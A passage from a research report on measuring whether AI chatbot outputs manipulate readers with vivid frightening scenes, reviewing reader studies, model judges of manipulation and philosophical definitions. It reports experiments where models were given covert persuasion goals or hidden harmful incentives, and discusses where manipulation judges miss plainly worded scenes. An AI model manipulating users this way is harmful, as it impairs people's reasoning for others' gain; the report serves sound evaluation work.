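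The dials measured liking, though, so they can't show who was afraid. A frightened listener and an irritated one might both turn the dial down. Shanahan and colleagues treat movement in either direction as a sign of transportation, but the dials also moved during the definition of a flood, which has no characters to be absorbed in. They found more movement overall in the messages with stories, but those messages were about twice as long, which gave listeners more time to turn the dials.

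The study doesn't separate the effect of the situation from that of the wording either. The researchers wrote the hero and victim stories with different vocabularies collected in local interviews. The victim story warned that people could be "harmed or wiped out" and predicted "difficult and sad times", so its emotive words may explain the dip as well as its events do.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest adding physiological measures such as heart rate and facial coding, because a dial that runs from dislike to like doesn't measure how stirred up people are. This would help, but a faster heartbeat doesn't identify an emotion. A reader's pulse might rise from fear for the daughter or from anger at the advertiser, so the evaluator would still have to ask the reader which emotion they felt.

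### What a brain scan adds

In *Functional Brain Connectivity During Narrative Processing Relates to Transportation and Story Influence*, Vaccaro, Scott and colleagues (2021) scanned people while they listened to two podcast stories, each at least ten minutes long. One was about a neighbour dying of cancer and the other about two brothers hitchhiking. Afterwards, the 36 people in the analysis completed the short form of the Transportation Scale for each story. The researchers divided them into more and less transported groups and trained a program to distinguish the groups by their functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.

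Several connections distinguished the groups in one story, but only one did so in both. It linked the posterior medial cortex, which is involved in understanding stories and thinking about oneself, with the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is involved in language. The program classified 86% of listeners correctly for the cancer story and 81% for the hitchhiking story. Always guessing the larger group would have scored 56% and 50%. The researchers had not predicted this connection, and the best locations in the two stories were about a centimetre apart, so the finding needs replication.

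Even a solid replication wouldn't provide a test for text S. The program compared people who had heard the same story, so it couldn't show whether one text is more absorbing than another. It also used one measure of connectivity for each whole story, so it couldn't identify when anyone became absorbed. The scanner took one image a second, or more than 600 per story. Text S takes about ten seconds to read aloud, which would yield about ten images, far too few for this kind of analysis. For now, asking readers is cheaper and more informative.

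### Locating a rise in fear

An evaluator could combine the timing of the dial study with questions about fear to find out which part of a model's output frightens people. What follows is a proposal, not an established method. Readers would see the text one piece at a time and rate their fear from 0 to 10 after each piece. Different groups would read text S, the emotive version of the scene (which adds "terrifyingly", "precious" and "horribly") and the homework version. The averages here are invented:

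| After the piece about ... | Text S | With emotive words | Homework version |
|---|---|---|---|
| getting home at six | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| the back door | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| the bag on the stairs | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| the daughter | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.6 |

The useful quantity is the rise at each piece, compared between versions. For the final piece, the effect of the event is the rise in text S minus the change in the homework version:

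(6.4 − 3.4) − (0.6 − 0.9) = 3.3

The effect of the word "horribly" is the rise with emotive words minus the rise in text S:

(6.6 − 3.8) − (6.4 − 3.4) = −0.2

In this example, the daughter's silence causes nearly all of the late rise in fear, and "horribly" adds nothing. "Terrifyingly" adds 0.5 at the back door, where the event itself adds 1.8. An evaluator with only the emotive version couldn't separate the effect of the emotive words from that of the alarming events, because the words appear at the same points as the events.

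The trace shows when fear rises, but the cause sometimes comes earlier in the text. The silence is alarming partly because the bag implied that the daughter was home. To test this, the evaluator could replace the bag with a neutral object and see whether fear then rises less at the silence.

Stopping readers after every piece may also make them less absorbed in the text. Another group could read text S without interruption and rate their fear once, at the end. If their average is close to 6.4, the interruptions probably had little effect.

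Having people turn a dial while they listen to a recording would avoid the interruptions but introduce a delay. If they take two seconds to react and the speaker reads 150 words a minute, they turn the dial five words late. In text S, only the four words of "Fit a monitored alarm" come after the daughter's silence. Researchers who ignored the delay would therefore miss most of the rise or attribute it to the recommendation.

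The number of readers matters too. For Su and colleagues' literary excerpts, the correlations between one reader and the average of the others (0.52 for pleasantness and 0.27 for arousal) imply correlations of about their squares, 0.27 and 0.07, between two individual readers, if each average came from many readers. The reliability of an average over k readers is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two readers. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 11 readers for pleasantness and 51 for arousal. Fear in text S may vary less between readers than arousal did in those excerpts, but a trace from five people would probably be mostly noise.

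Readers' responses are harder to measure in real chats because every user sees a different text. The evaluator could have the model insert either the alarming scene or a neutral passage, chosen at random, at a fixed point in each chat, and compare how much users' fear changes just after each one. Looking for rises in fear after alarming passages in ordinary chats would be less reliable, because the model may describe dangers mainly to people who are already worried.

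### How questions affect the answers

A question can create the feeling it is supposed to measure. "How afraid were you that an intruder had hurt the daughter?" suggests an intruder to a reader who hadn't thought of one. It's safer to ask about several emotions, including amusement and boredom, and to give the same list to readers of the homework version. Any fear the list produces should then appear in both groups.

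The order of questions also matters. Someone who has just reported being terrified may feel inconsistent calling a burglary unlikely. Green and Brock asked about beliefs before absorption, which protects the answers about beliefs but may affect those about absorption. Randomising the order would reveal such effects, and giving fear questions and belief questions to separate groups would avoid them. When beliefs are measured before reading, a long gap between the questions and the text helps. Isberner and colleagues asked people about their sense of control over their lives at least a week before showing them stories on that theme.

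Readers may also guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly. Anyone trained to turn a dial as they read knows they are supposed to react. Shanahan and colleagues excluded four people whose dials barely moved, judging that they hadn't followed the instructions, but some of them may have felt very little. Excluding four people out of 90 can't have changed the results much, but an evaluator who routinely dropped unresponsive readers would overestimate how moving a text is.

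A behavioural measure can reduce this problem. For example, researchers could offer participants a choice of several free leaflets after the study, including one about alarms. If readers of text S report more fear and greater interest in alarms but don't take the alarm leaflet more often, they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Why mediation analysis isn't proof

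Researchers often use mediation analysis to argue that a story changed beliefs by absorbing people. They estimate how much the story raises absorption and how strongly absorption predicts belief among people who read the same version, and multiply the two. Randomly assigning people to versions makes the first estimate trustworthy but not the second, because people's level of absorption wasn't randomly assigned.

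In this invented example, absorption has no effect at all on the intention to buy an alarm:

absorption = 0.8 × scene + U + e

intention = 0.3 × scene + 0.5 × U

"Scene" is 1 for people who read the scene and 0 for everyone else. U is suggestibility, which raises both absorption and intention, and e is random variation. U and e are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Among people who read the same version, absorption predicts intention with a slope of 0.5/2 = 0.25. A standard analysis multiplies this slope by 0.8, the scene's effect on absorption, to get 0.2. This would attribute two-thirds of the scene's total effect of 0.3 to absorption, when the correct share is zero.

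Vaccaro and colleagues' data suggest that this kind of confounding occurs. People who were more transported by the cancer story were more willing to donate to cancer research (a correlation of 0.43), but they were also more willing to sign an unrelated petition about the dangers of hitchhiking, and that correlation was almost as strong (0.38). They may just have been more agreeable people, or a moving story may have made them more generous in general. It's hard to tell with 36 people.

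In Green and Brock's fourth experiment, accounting for transportation weakened the link between the reading instructions and beliefs, as expected if the instructions affected beliefs through transportation. But the students answered the belief questions before the transportation questions, so agreeing with the story's values could have led them to report more absorption. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* reports that the same narrative's pattern of indirect effects, through transportation and counterarguing, differed across three independent samples.

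An evaluator who only wants to know whether scenes persuade can compare randomly assigned versions without mediation analysis. The mechanism matters more for judging whether a scene impaired someone's reasoning, but comparing a reliable alarm with a faulty one tests that more directly than mediation analysis does.

### Simulated readers

Asking a language model how a reader would feel is cheaper than recruiting 50 people for every output. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 support using a model instead mainly for average responses, which models tracked fairly well in Su and colleagues' study. The models' good results in *CAREBench* are less relevant here, because inferring a writer's emotion from the writer's own account is easier than predicting a stranger's reaction to an advertisement.

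Models predicted individual readers' reactions poorly in Greschner and colleagues' experiments, and personal details didn't reliably help in *CAREBench*. Prompting one model to play 50 different parents is therefore unlikely to reproduce the range of reactions among 50 real parents. An average reaction can also hide those of the readers who matter most, such as the few anxious parents whom text S might terrify.

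To validate a simulated reader, the evaluator should test whether it predicts how people's ratings differ between matched versions of a text, and whether its fear ratings rise at the same piece of the text as people's do. A good correlation with human ratings across many texts isn't enough, because a model could achieve it by rating every burglary text as frightening and every gardening text as calm, while giving the open-door and homework versions the same score. The test texts should be new, since the model's training data may include published stories along with readers' reactions to them.

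A model that passed could screen thousands of outputs and select those that seem likely to frighten people, which human readers would then rate. Those readers should also rate a random sample of the outputs that the model classified as harmless. Otherwise, nobody would find the frightening scenes that the model missed.

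## Model judges of manipulation and actual belief change

A model judge is a language model prompted to label or rate another model's output. It checks whether a text contains a technique such as an appeal to fear, whereas a simulated reader predicts how a person will react to the text. Judges can label thousands of outputs, and they are usually right on clear examples. But researchers have so far learned little from these labels about how much people change their minds, and most of the definitions the judges use fit text S poorly.

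### Definitions, examples and labels

To build a judge, a developer writes a prompt that defines each manipulative cue, adds a few labelled examples and specifies the answer format, such as "yes" or "no" for each cue. The developer then runs the judge on texts that people have labelled independently and checks how often its labels match theirs.

Akbulut and colleagues chose eight cues after consulting outside experts: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, disparaging an out-group, sowing doubt about a person's surroundings, and sowing doubt about their perception. The list omits appeals to authority, so a judge limited to these cues cannot detect them. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, authority-based cues had the strongest effect, and people took longest to recover from them.

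The exact definitions matter too. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as arousing excessive negative emotions by exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. Whether text S exaggerates the danger depends on how common burglary is where the reader lives. A judge given only text S doesn't have that information, and the calm wording may make it more likely to answer "no".

### Whether existing categories fit text S

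For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 film dialogues and had annotators label the manipulator's technique and the vulnerability it targets. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025), which compares its own data with MentalManip, defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state for the manipulator's benefit. By that definition, text S is manipulative if it comes from an alarm company but not if it comes from a neighbour. The definition would also cover nearly every successful advertisement.

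The vulnerability labels are more promising, because a judge could record that text S targets a parent's worry about a child. But film dialogue is an odd basis for training a judge of chatbot advice. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) argues that films follow tropes and may not reflect everyday conversation. It uses reality shows instead, which are only a partial improvement.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to score conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. Its rule for "emotional blackmail" includes implying that family members will come to harm if the user doesn't follow the advice. Text S arguably does this, since it shows a child in possible danger and then recommends an alarm. The "false urgency" category fits less well because text S sets no deadline.

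Their judge has an unusual advantage because it read both each tested model's reply and the strategy the model wrote down beforehand. A note such as "this parent worries about the daughter, so describe her not answering" (invented here) would reveal the purpose of a plainly worded scene. However, an evaluator may not have access to such notes, and the notes can't show how the scene affects a reader.

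*ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 categories to detect disinformation: six kinds of persuasive rhetoric, five emotions and six narrative roles. "Fear" covers language designed to make readers feel threatened, and "anxiety" covers hidden dangers in everyday practices. Either could apply to text S. The "victim" role fits less well, because the text never shows that anyone has harmed the daughter.

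Four language models vote on each of these categories. If p is the share that vote "yes" and H is their disagreement (0 when they are unanimous, 1 when they split evenly), the final label is

p(1 − αH) + 0.5αH,

where α sets how strongly disagreement pulls the label towards 0.5. If three of the four see fear in text S, p is 0.75 and H is 0.81. With α at 0.5, a value assumed here, the label is 0.65. This is a sensible way to record doubt, but it measures only whether the models agree. If all four overlook a plain scene, the label is a confident zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct biases the models share, and they haven't tested with people whether the resulting explanations are useful.

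| Category | Why it could fit text S | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Mental manipulation (*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*) | An alarm company gains if the parent buys | The text doesn't identify its sender |
| Emotional blackmail (Yue and colleagues) | It hints at harm to a child | It doesn't threaten or blame the reader |
| Fear or anxiety (Luo and colleagues) | A danger appears in an ordinary home | The danger is only implied |
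| Appeal to fear (Akbulut and colleagues) | It may exaggerate the risk | The text alone can't settle that |

A judge's instructions for doubtful cases could easily decide its verdict. Luo and colleagues tell their models to be conservative and answer "No" when they aren't fully sure. Yue and colleagues tell their judge not to give a zero lightly, and to score even one extra sentence of empathy if the model planned it as a tactic. The first judge would tend to miss text S, and the second might flag a chatbot for being kind. Any difference between the two judges' rates of manipulation would partly reflect these instructions.

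### Nine experiments with real outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of domain (public policy, finance or health) and country, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then discussed the topic with Gemini for at least five turns. In about half of these chats, the researchers explicitly instructed the model to use cues. In the rest, they gave it only its covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The remaining third of participants read information cards. These were also one-sided, so the experiments compare persuasive conversation with persuasive reading rather than with no persuasion.

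All participants then gave a final opinion and were offered two choices that appeared to have consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask for a financial adviser or invest a real bonus payment. In health, they compared two food supplements, and could ask for a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. Participants learned afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

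A belief counted as strengthened if a participant moved at least half the remaining distance towards the side they already favoured. Participants who started on the side opposite the model or the cards could instead change sides. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Domain | Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
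| Policy | Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy | Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance | Invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
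| Health | Asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health | Paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 of 644 people strengthened their belief after talking to the model with explicit instructions, so 328 did not. Among people who read the cards, 99 of 588 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

(316/328) ÷ (99/489) ≈ 0.963 ÷ 0.202 ≈ 4.8.

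The shares of people who strengthened their belief were 49% and 17%, a ratio of about 2.9. The odds ratio of 4.8 is higher because odds ratios exaggerate such comparisons when an outcome is common, so the percentages are a better guide to the size of the effect.

The explicit instructions made a statistically significant difference in only three of the 12 rows: strengthened belief in finance, and both belief measures in health. They made no detectable difference to any behaviour. In the policy chats, they had no significant effect on any outcome, although they more than tripled the share of responses with a cue.

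The extra cues may still have had an effect. On policy, the counts are compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer people changing sides to 10 points more. But the results show that an evaluator can't assume a model that uses three times as many cues will be noticeably more persuasive.

The results also depend on what the control group saw. In the health domain, the model without explicit instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the control group's cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the cards were unusually persuasive there because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others.

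Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action, so measuring only beliefs would have been misleading.

### How accurate the judge was

The cue rates in the policy chats, 30.3% with explicit instructions and 8.8% without, depend on the judge. Akbulut and colleagues first tested it on clear examples that two to five outside experts had labelled. It was 94.8% accurate: 92.8% of the examples it flagged had the cue (precision), and it flagged 93.8% of the examples that had the cue (recall).

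They then built a harder challenge set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, taking up to 100 per cue. Two people labelled each response. The updated judge's accuracy on this set was only 0.573, and its precision was 0.699.

The drop may not be entirely due to the judge. In a small sample from the challenge set, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of the cues than laypeople have. But 0.15 is still low agreement. It seems more likely that the definitions don't settle the hard cases, and if so, no judge could score well on them.

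The challenge set is also built from responses an earlier judge had flagged, so it can't be used to test for cues that judge overlooked. This matters for text S because a judge could miss every frightening scene described in plain words and still do well on a test that leaves those scenes out.

The results on clear examples also don't give the judge's error rate in real chats. They imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.6% of examples without the cue. If it made independent errors at that rate for all eight cues, it would flag about 31% of responses that contained none. Yet when the model had no explicit instructions, the judge flagged only 8.8% of real responses, and that figure includes correct flags. Its errors in real chats must have been rarer or concentrated in the same responses. People would have to label a random sample of real responses to find out how many of the 8.8% were flagged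 correctly.

### Why fear can look unpersuasive

Appeals to fear may correlate negatively with belief change because the model used them more with participants who were already resistant. Akbulut and colleagues randomised the model's instructions but not the individual cues, which the model chose while reading the participant's replies.

In this invented example, fear has no effect on anyone:

| Participants | Conversations | With an appeal to fear | Share who change their belief |
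|---|---|---|---|
| Open to persuasion | 100 | 20 | 60% |
| Resistant | 100 | 60 | 20% |

In the 80 conversations with an appeal to fear, 12 open participants and 12 resistant ones change their belief, or 30% overall. In the other 120, 48 open participants and 8 resistant ones do, or 47%. Fear appears to reduce persuasion by 17 points only because the model uses it mostly on resistant people.

The positive correlation for disparaging an out-group could arise in the opposite way, if the model did this mainly with people who already seemed to agree. An evaluator could check whether appeals to fear usually follow an objection in the chats. Inserting the appeals at random would be a better test, but the result would apply only to fear as the judge defines it, which means exaggerated or invented danger. It wouldn't show what happens when a model describes a real danger accurately and vividly.

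### Detector scores and belief change

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) compared several judges' assessments with actual belief change. Each of the 1,035 participants in the US and the UK chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the discussion, they rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

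In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as steering people towards unnecessary spending, or prosocial, such as pointing out cheaper options. In some it also had the participant's profile.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion, including Wang and colleagues'. Eight of the nine scores did not correlate significantly with the size of the belief change (correlations between −0.05 and 0.04). The exception was a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, which had a correlation of 0.137 and so accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief change.

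Shen and colleagues next asked four models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the initial rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the participant's profile noticeably improved only one model's predictions. The researchers conclude that detecting manipulative language and predicting belief change are different tasks, and that safety work should focus more on the second.

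The tasks do differ, but the gap between 0.137 and 0.46 probably overstates the advantage of direct prediction. The predictors, unlike the detectors, saw the initial rating, which can predict change without any information about the conversation. Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points. Extreme first answers also tend to be followed by more moderate ones, partly because people use the scale inconsistently.

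A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If ratings are equally spread out before and after the conversation, and the two correlate at ρ, then the correlation between the initial rating and the change is

−√((1 − ρ)/2).

If we assume ρ = 0.7, this is −0.39. A program that ignored the conversation and predicted that everyone would move towards the average could therefore reach a correlation of 0.39, about the same as the weakest of the four models. Shen and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so it isn't clear how much the models' predictions depended on the conversations.

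The two tests also measured different things. For the detectors, a rise of 20 points and a fall of 20 points counted as the same amount of change. The prediction test appears to have counted direction too, which gave the predictors another advantage, because a model can often infer the direction from the side the chatbot takes. This can't explain everything, since GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54 among personalised chats with a harmful incentive, where the chatbot was presumably always pushing the same way. A fairer test would give both methods the initial rating and score them on the same outcome.

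In absolute terms, the predictions weren't very accurate. GPT-4o's typical error (root mean square) was 20 points, while always guessing the average change would give an error of about 22, the standard deviation of the belief changes.

The abstract says that the models systematically underestimate how much people's beliefs shift, but the results table doesn't support this. Beliefs shifted by 3.3 points on average. Without personal profiles, GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.1 predicted 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1. So one model clearly underestimated the change, one was about right and two overestimated it. An evaluator who scaled up every model's predictions to correct for underestimation would make the Gemini and Llama predictions worse.

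All four models are old, and newer ones may do better. But *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives a specific reason to doubt their predictions for text S. It compared language models with people on an online forum where users confirm whether a reply changed their view. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They were also harder to persuade when asked to judge as an observer instead of playing the person being persuaded. A model judge is usually an observer, so both effects may lead it to underestimate how persuasive a frightening scene is.

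### Simulated users give tidier results

Yue and colleagues report a far stronger link between manipulation and its effects. They tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios and found that the total manipulation score correlated at −0.89 with the user's resistance. Emotional blackmail, the strategy closest to text S, correlated at −0.81. If these figures applied to people, counting cues would predict harm very well.

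But the users were also GPT-4o. Their instructions were to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the chatbot targeted their weaknesses, so some of the link comes from the instructions. The judge also scored manipulation and resistance in the same answer. A judge that has just listed several manipulative strategies is likely to attribute the user's next concession to them. Finally, the correlation uses 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual conversations, which a judge has to deal with in practice.

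The comparison with human annotators is more useful. Fourteen people labelled 1,680 of the conversations, and their total scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459 after the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person scored. This shows moderate agreement about which conversations are worse, but not that the judge's scores are right in absolute terms, since some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120.

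Simulated users can also change how often a model uses cues. When Akbulut and colleagues ran policy chats with simulated participants, the judge found cues in 64.5% of responses with explicit instructions and 22.3% without, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think real and simulated participants interact with the model differently. Simulated chats may still be useful for comparing models, but these figures give no reason to trust the cue rates they produce. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks mostly test whether models manipulate, and provide much less information about how this varies with the situation.

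### A judge that records the situation

Shen and colleagues' own list of tactics includes "singular vivid case", a specific, emotionally vivid story told to persuade someone to act. None of the detectors they tested used this list. The tactic fits text S more closely than any category above, but a single label for vivid stories would also cover harmless ones, and it wouldn't record what makes a scene frightening.

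A judge could instead describe the situation before anyone decides whether it is manipulative. The rubric proposed here has four fields: the event, the person at risk, the implied consequence and the offered remedy. The last two roughly cover the threat and efficacy components of a fear appeal. For the alarm texts, a good judge should give answers like these:

| Text | Event | Person at risk | Implied consequence | Offered remedy |
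|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | A parent finds the back door open and gets no answer from the daughter | The reader's child | An intruder may have harmed her | An alarm, with no reason to think it works |
| Homework version | A parent comes home to a locked door and a daughter doing homework | Nobody | None | The same |
| W | None | Nobody in particular | None, though the text calls burglary terrifying | An alarm, praised as a relief |
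| N | A sensor sends a signal when a door opens | Nobody in particular | None | An alarm, with an account of how it works |

For each field, the judge should quote the words it relied on and mark the answer as stated, implied, absent or, in doubtful cases, unclear. The quotations let a person quickly spot unsupported inferences, such as a report that a child is in danger based only on the word "alarm". An evaluator who also wants to predict the emotion could add appraisal labels, such as whether the outcome is uncertain.

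The judge should read the whole conversation, because the threat and the remedy may appear in different replies. Yue and colleagues found that emotional blackmail appeared mainly in later turns, which a judge reading only the opening would miss. The judge should first work without the model's private notes, since the reader never sees them. A second pass with the notes could show whether the model chose the scene to frighten someone.

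The prompt shouldn't ask whether the danger is exaggerated unless the judge also gets reliable facts about it, such as the local burglary rate.

### Checking the judge

Before anyone tests the judge, several people should independently fill in the four fields for the same outputs. If they can't agree on who is at risk, the definition needs revising, and a score for the judge's accuracy would mean little. People will probably agree more about the event than about the implied consequence, so the evaluator should report agreement for each field separately.

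The second check uses matched texts. The judge should flag a child at risk in the open-door scene but not in the homework version, and its answer shouldn't change if someone adds "terrifyingly" to either. An evaluator should count a pair as correct only if the judge gets both texts right, because a judge that flagged danger in every text about a house would get about half the individual texts right but none of the pairs. The set should include the surprise party and the unplugged carbon monoxide detector, along with scenes unrelated to the home, so that the judge can't succeed by recognising burglary stories.

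The third check estimates how many scenes the judge misses in real outputs. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 outputs and flags 500, of which people confirm 400. Its precision is 80%, but that doesn't measure how many scenes it missed in the 9,500 outputs it cleared. If people read a random 300 of those and find three frightening scenes, the best estimate is that the judge missed about 95 in total, so its recall is 400/495, or 81%. Because three is a small number, the plausible range is wide, from about 20 missed scenes to 275, which puts recall between 59% and 95%. The only way to narrow that range is to read more of the cleared outputs, which is tedious.

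A judge that is highly accurate on a balanced test set can also produce mostly false alarms when the content it looks for is rare. Suppose a judge finds 94% of frightening scenes and wrongly flags 4.6% of other texts, similar to Akbulut and colleagues' results on clear examples. If only ten in every 1,000 outputs contain such a scene, the judge will flag about nine of them along with about 46 harmless texts, so about five out of six flags will be wrong. People can review the flags, but the evaluator shouldn't report the raw total as the model's propensity to write such scenes.

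These checks establish only that the judge describes texts correctly. To learn whether its descriptions predict persuasion, the evaluator needs to randomly assign readers to matched versions and measure their beliefs before and after reading. The evaluator can then test whether the judge's answers predict which scenes change beliefs more than their neutral counterparts do, and whether they do so better than a word count or the readers' initial beliefs alone. This test should be repeated for each kind of product and each country where the model will give advice, because Akbulut and colleagues' results varied so much between them. If the predictions fail, the evaluator can still use the rubric to find frightening scenes for people to review, but a higher count wouldn't mean that the model is more persuasive.

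## When a vivid situation is manipulative

A judge could find every frightening scene in a model's outputs without identifying which ones were manipulative. In an invented example, a fire service sends a true account to homes without smoke alarms: "The battery was in a drawer. The neighbours saw smoke at ten past two. Both boys were upstairs." A chatbot that earns a commission on burglar alarms shows text S to a parent on a street where burglary is very rare. If readers of both texts rate their fear at 6 out of 10, any measure of situational affect would give the texts the same score, even though most people would object only to the sales story.

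### Bypassing and impairing reason

So far, this report has defined manipulation as influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. "Bypasses" doesn't help much with text S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, taken literally, the word fits imagined cases such as subliminal advertising that works, but not guilt trips or stoking someone's fear, because the target still deliberates. The parent who reads text S also deliberates, about the back door and the price of an alarm. Taken loosely, to mean any non-rational influence, "bypasses" would cover even dressing up for a job interview.

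The word "impairs" is more useful. The encyclopedia describes Massimo Renzo's view that manipulators exploit people's reasoning to make them respond less well to the reasons they have. An alarm company might exploit the parent's love for the daughter and ability to plan ahead. The encyclopedia notes that accounts like this leave open which reasons count. An alarm may not be worth its price as protection against burglary but still be worth it to someone who sleeps better with it, so an evaluator has to decide whether better sleep counts before calling the purchase a mistake.

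### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover if they tried. The parent can read every word of text S, but the commission may be hidden, and so may the fact that the chatbot chose a scene about a daughter because the parent had mentioned one earlier.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can also be obvious, as guilt trips usually are. In another example, an expert in targeted advertising recognises that the baby-product adverts she sees as she nears 30 are aimed at her. She tries to ignore them but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Similarly, a parent who has worked in sales might see what text S is for and still lie awake.

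Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target notices. A car salesperson who plays on buyers' pride would be manipulating only the inattentive ones, and the obvious remedy would be to educate buyers instead of restraining sellers. This objection seems weaker, since a defender of the requirement can say that the salesperson tried to manipulate the buyer, failed, and deserves blame for trying. The examples of obvious manipulation matter more to an evaluator, because they suggest that disclosing a commission might not remove a scene's effect. Hidden goals can also be benign, as some of the incentives in Shen and colleagues' chats were.

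### Faulty mental states

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) developed the idea that manipulation is an attempt to induce a faulty mental state. Such states include false beliefs, misplaced attention, emotions that don't fit the situation, and desires that conflict with what people think they have most reason to do.

On Noggle's account, describing starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail isn't manipulative if the aim is for the listener to give their suffering its proper weight. But suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, hoping that her anxiety will make her give in. Jack is manipulating her, because the risk to her job, although real, has nothing to do with the decision.

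On Noggle's account, the burglary example is manipulative and the fire example is not, because only the fear of fire fits the risk. The account also covers omissions, such as a charity appeal that leaves out the fact that most of the money goes on overheads.

It is difficult to decide whose estimate of the risk should be the standard. Noggle uses the influencer's own view, so an advertiser who sincerely but greatly overestimates the risk of burglary isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who is honestly mistaken isn't lying. That standard is hard to apply to a language model, because it's often unclear what the model's own estimate of the risk on a particular street is. According to the encyclopedia, other philosophers prefer an objective standard, which an evaluator can apply by looking up the burglary rate. But an objective standard would also count honest errors as manipulation, so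 the evaluator should check what information the model had before calling an exaggerated risk manipulative.

The encyclopedia adds that nagging and peer pressure don't seem to involve a faulty mental state. In a later version of the theory, Noggle replies that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which he also counts as a mistake. An example would be a parent who knows the alarm is a waste of money but buys it to stop the chatbot's reminders.

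### Carelessness about reasons

On Klenk's own account, an influencer is manipulative when they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for it. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness" but now calls it "indifference". *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "carelessness" suggested lazy people, whereas manipulators can be clever and plan thoroughly.

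Suppose a company tries a hundred messages, finds that text S sells the most alarms, and uses it everywhere. On a street with many burglaries, the fear it causes may fit the risk. On Klenk's account, the company is still manipulating people there, because it would have used text S whether or not the text showed them a reason to buy. The encyclopedia suggests that this approach could extend to software that selects whatever content works best, even if nobody intended it to manipulate anyone.

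An evaluator could test for indifference by giving a model the local burglary rate and varying it. If the model uses the frightening scene as often at 0.5% a year as at 5%, its choice doesn't depend on how much reason the reader has to worry. Klenk's definition has the drawback of being very broad, since it includes parents who get small children to do things without explaining why. Klenk accepts this because the definition leaves open whether a given case of manipulation is wrong.

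The three accounts differ on text S even when its wording stays the same. This table is based on the objective standard for faulty mental states and on the assumption that nothing else is hidden once the commission is disclosed.

| Situation | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-burglary street, commission disclosed, scene used only where burglary is common | No | No | Probably not |
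| The same, but the commission is hidden | Yes | No | Probably not |
| High-burglary street, commission disclosed, scene used everywhere because it sells | No | No | Yes |
| Quiet street, commission disclosed, scene used everywhere because it sells | No | Yes | Yes |

### One case against the statistics

Exemplification theory, which concerns the use of individual cases to illustrate a wider issue, suggests why a scene could create more fear than the risk deserves. According to the theory, people judge how common something is largely from the cases that come to mind, and they may give one memorable case more weight than a frequency stated in the same article. Green and Brock's results are consistent with this, since readers who were more absorbed in a story about a stabbing thought stabbings were more common.

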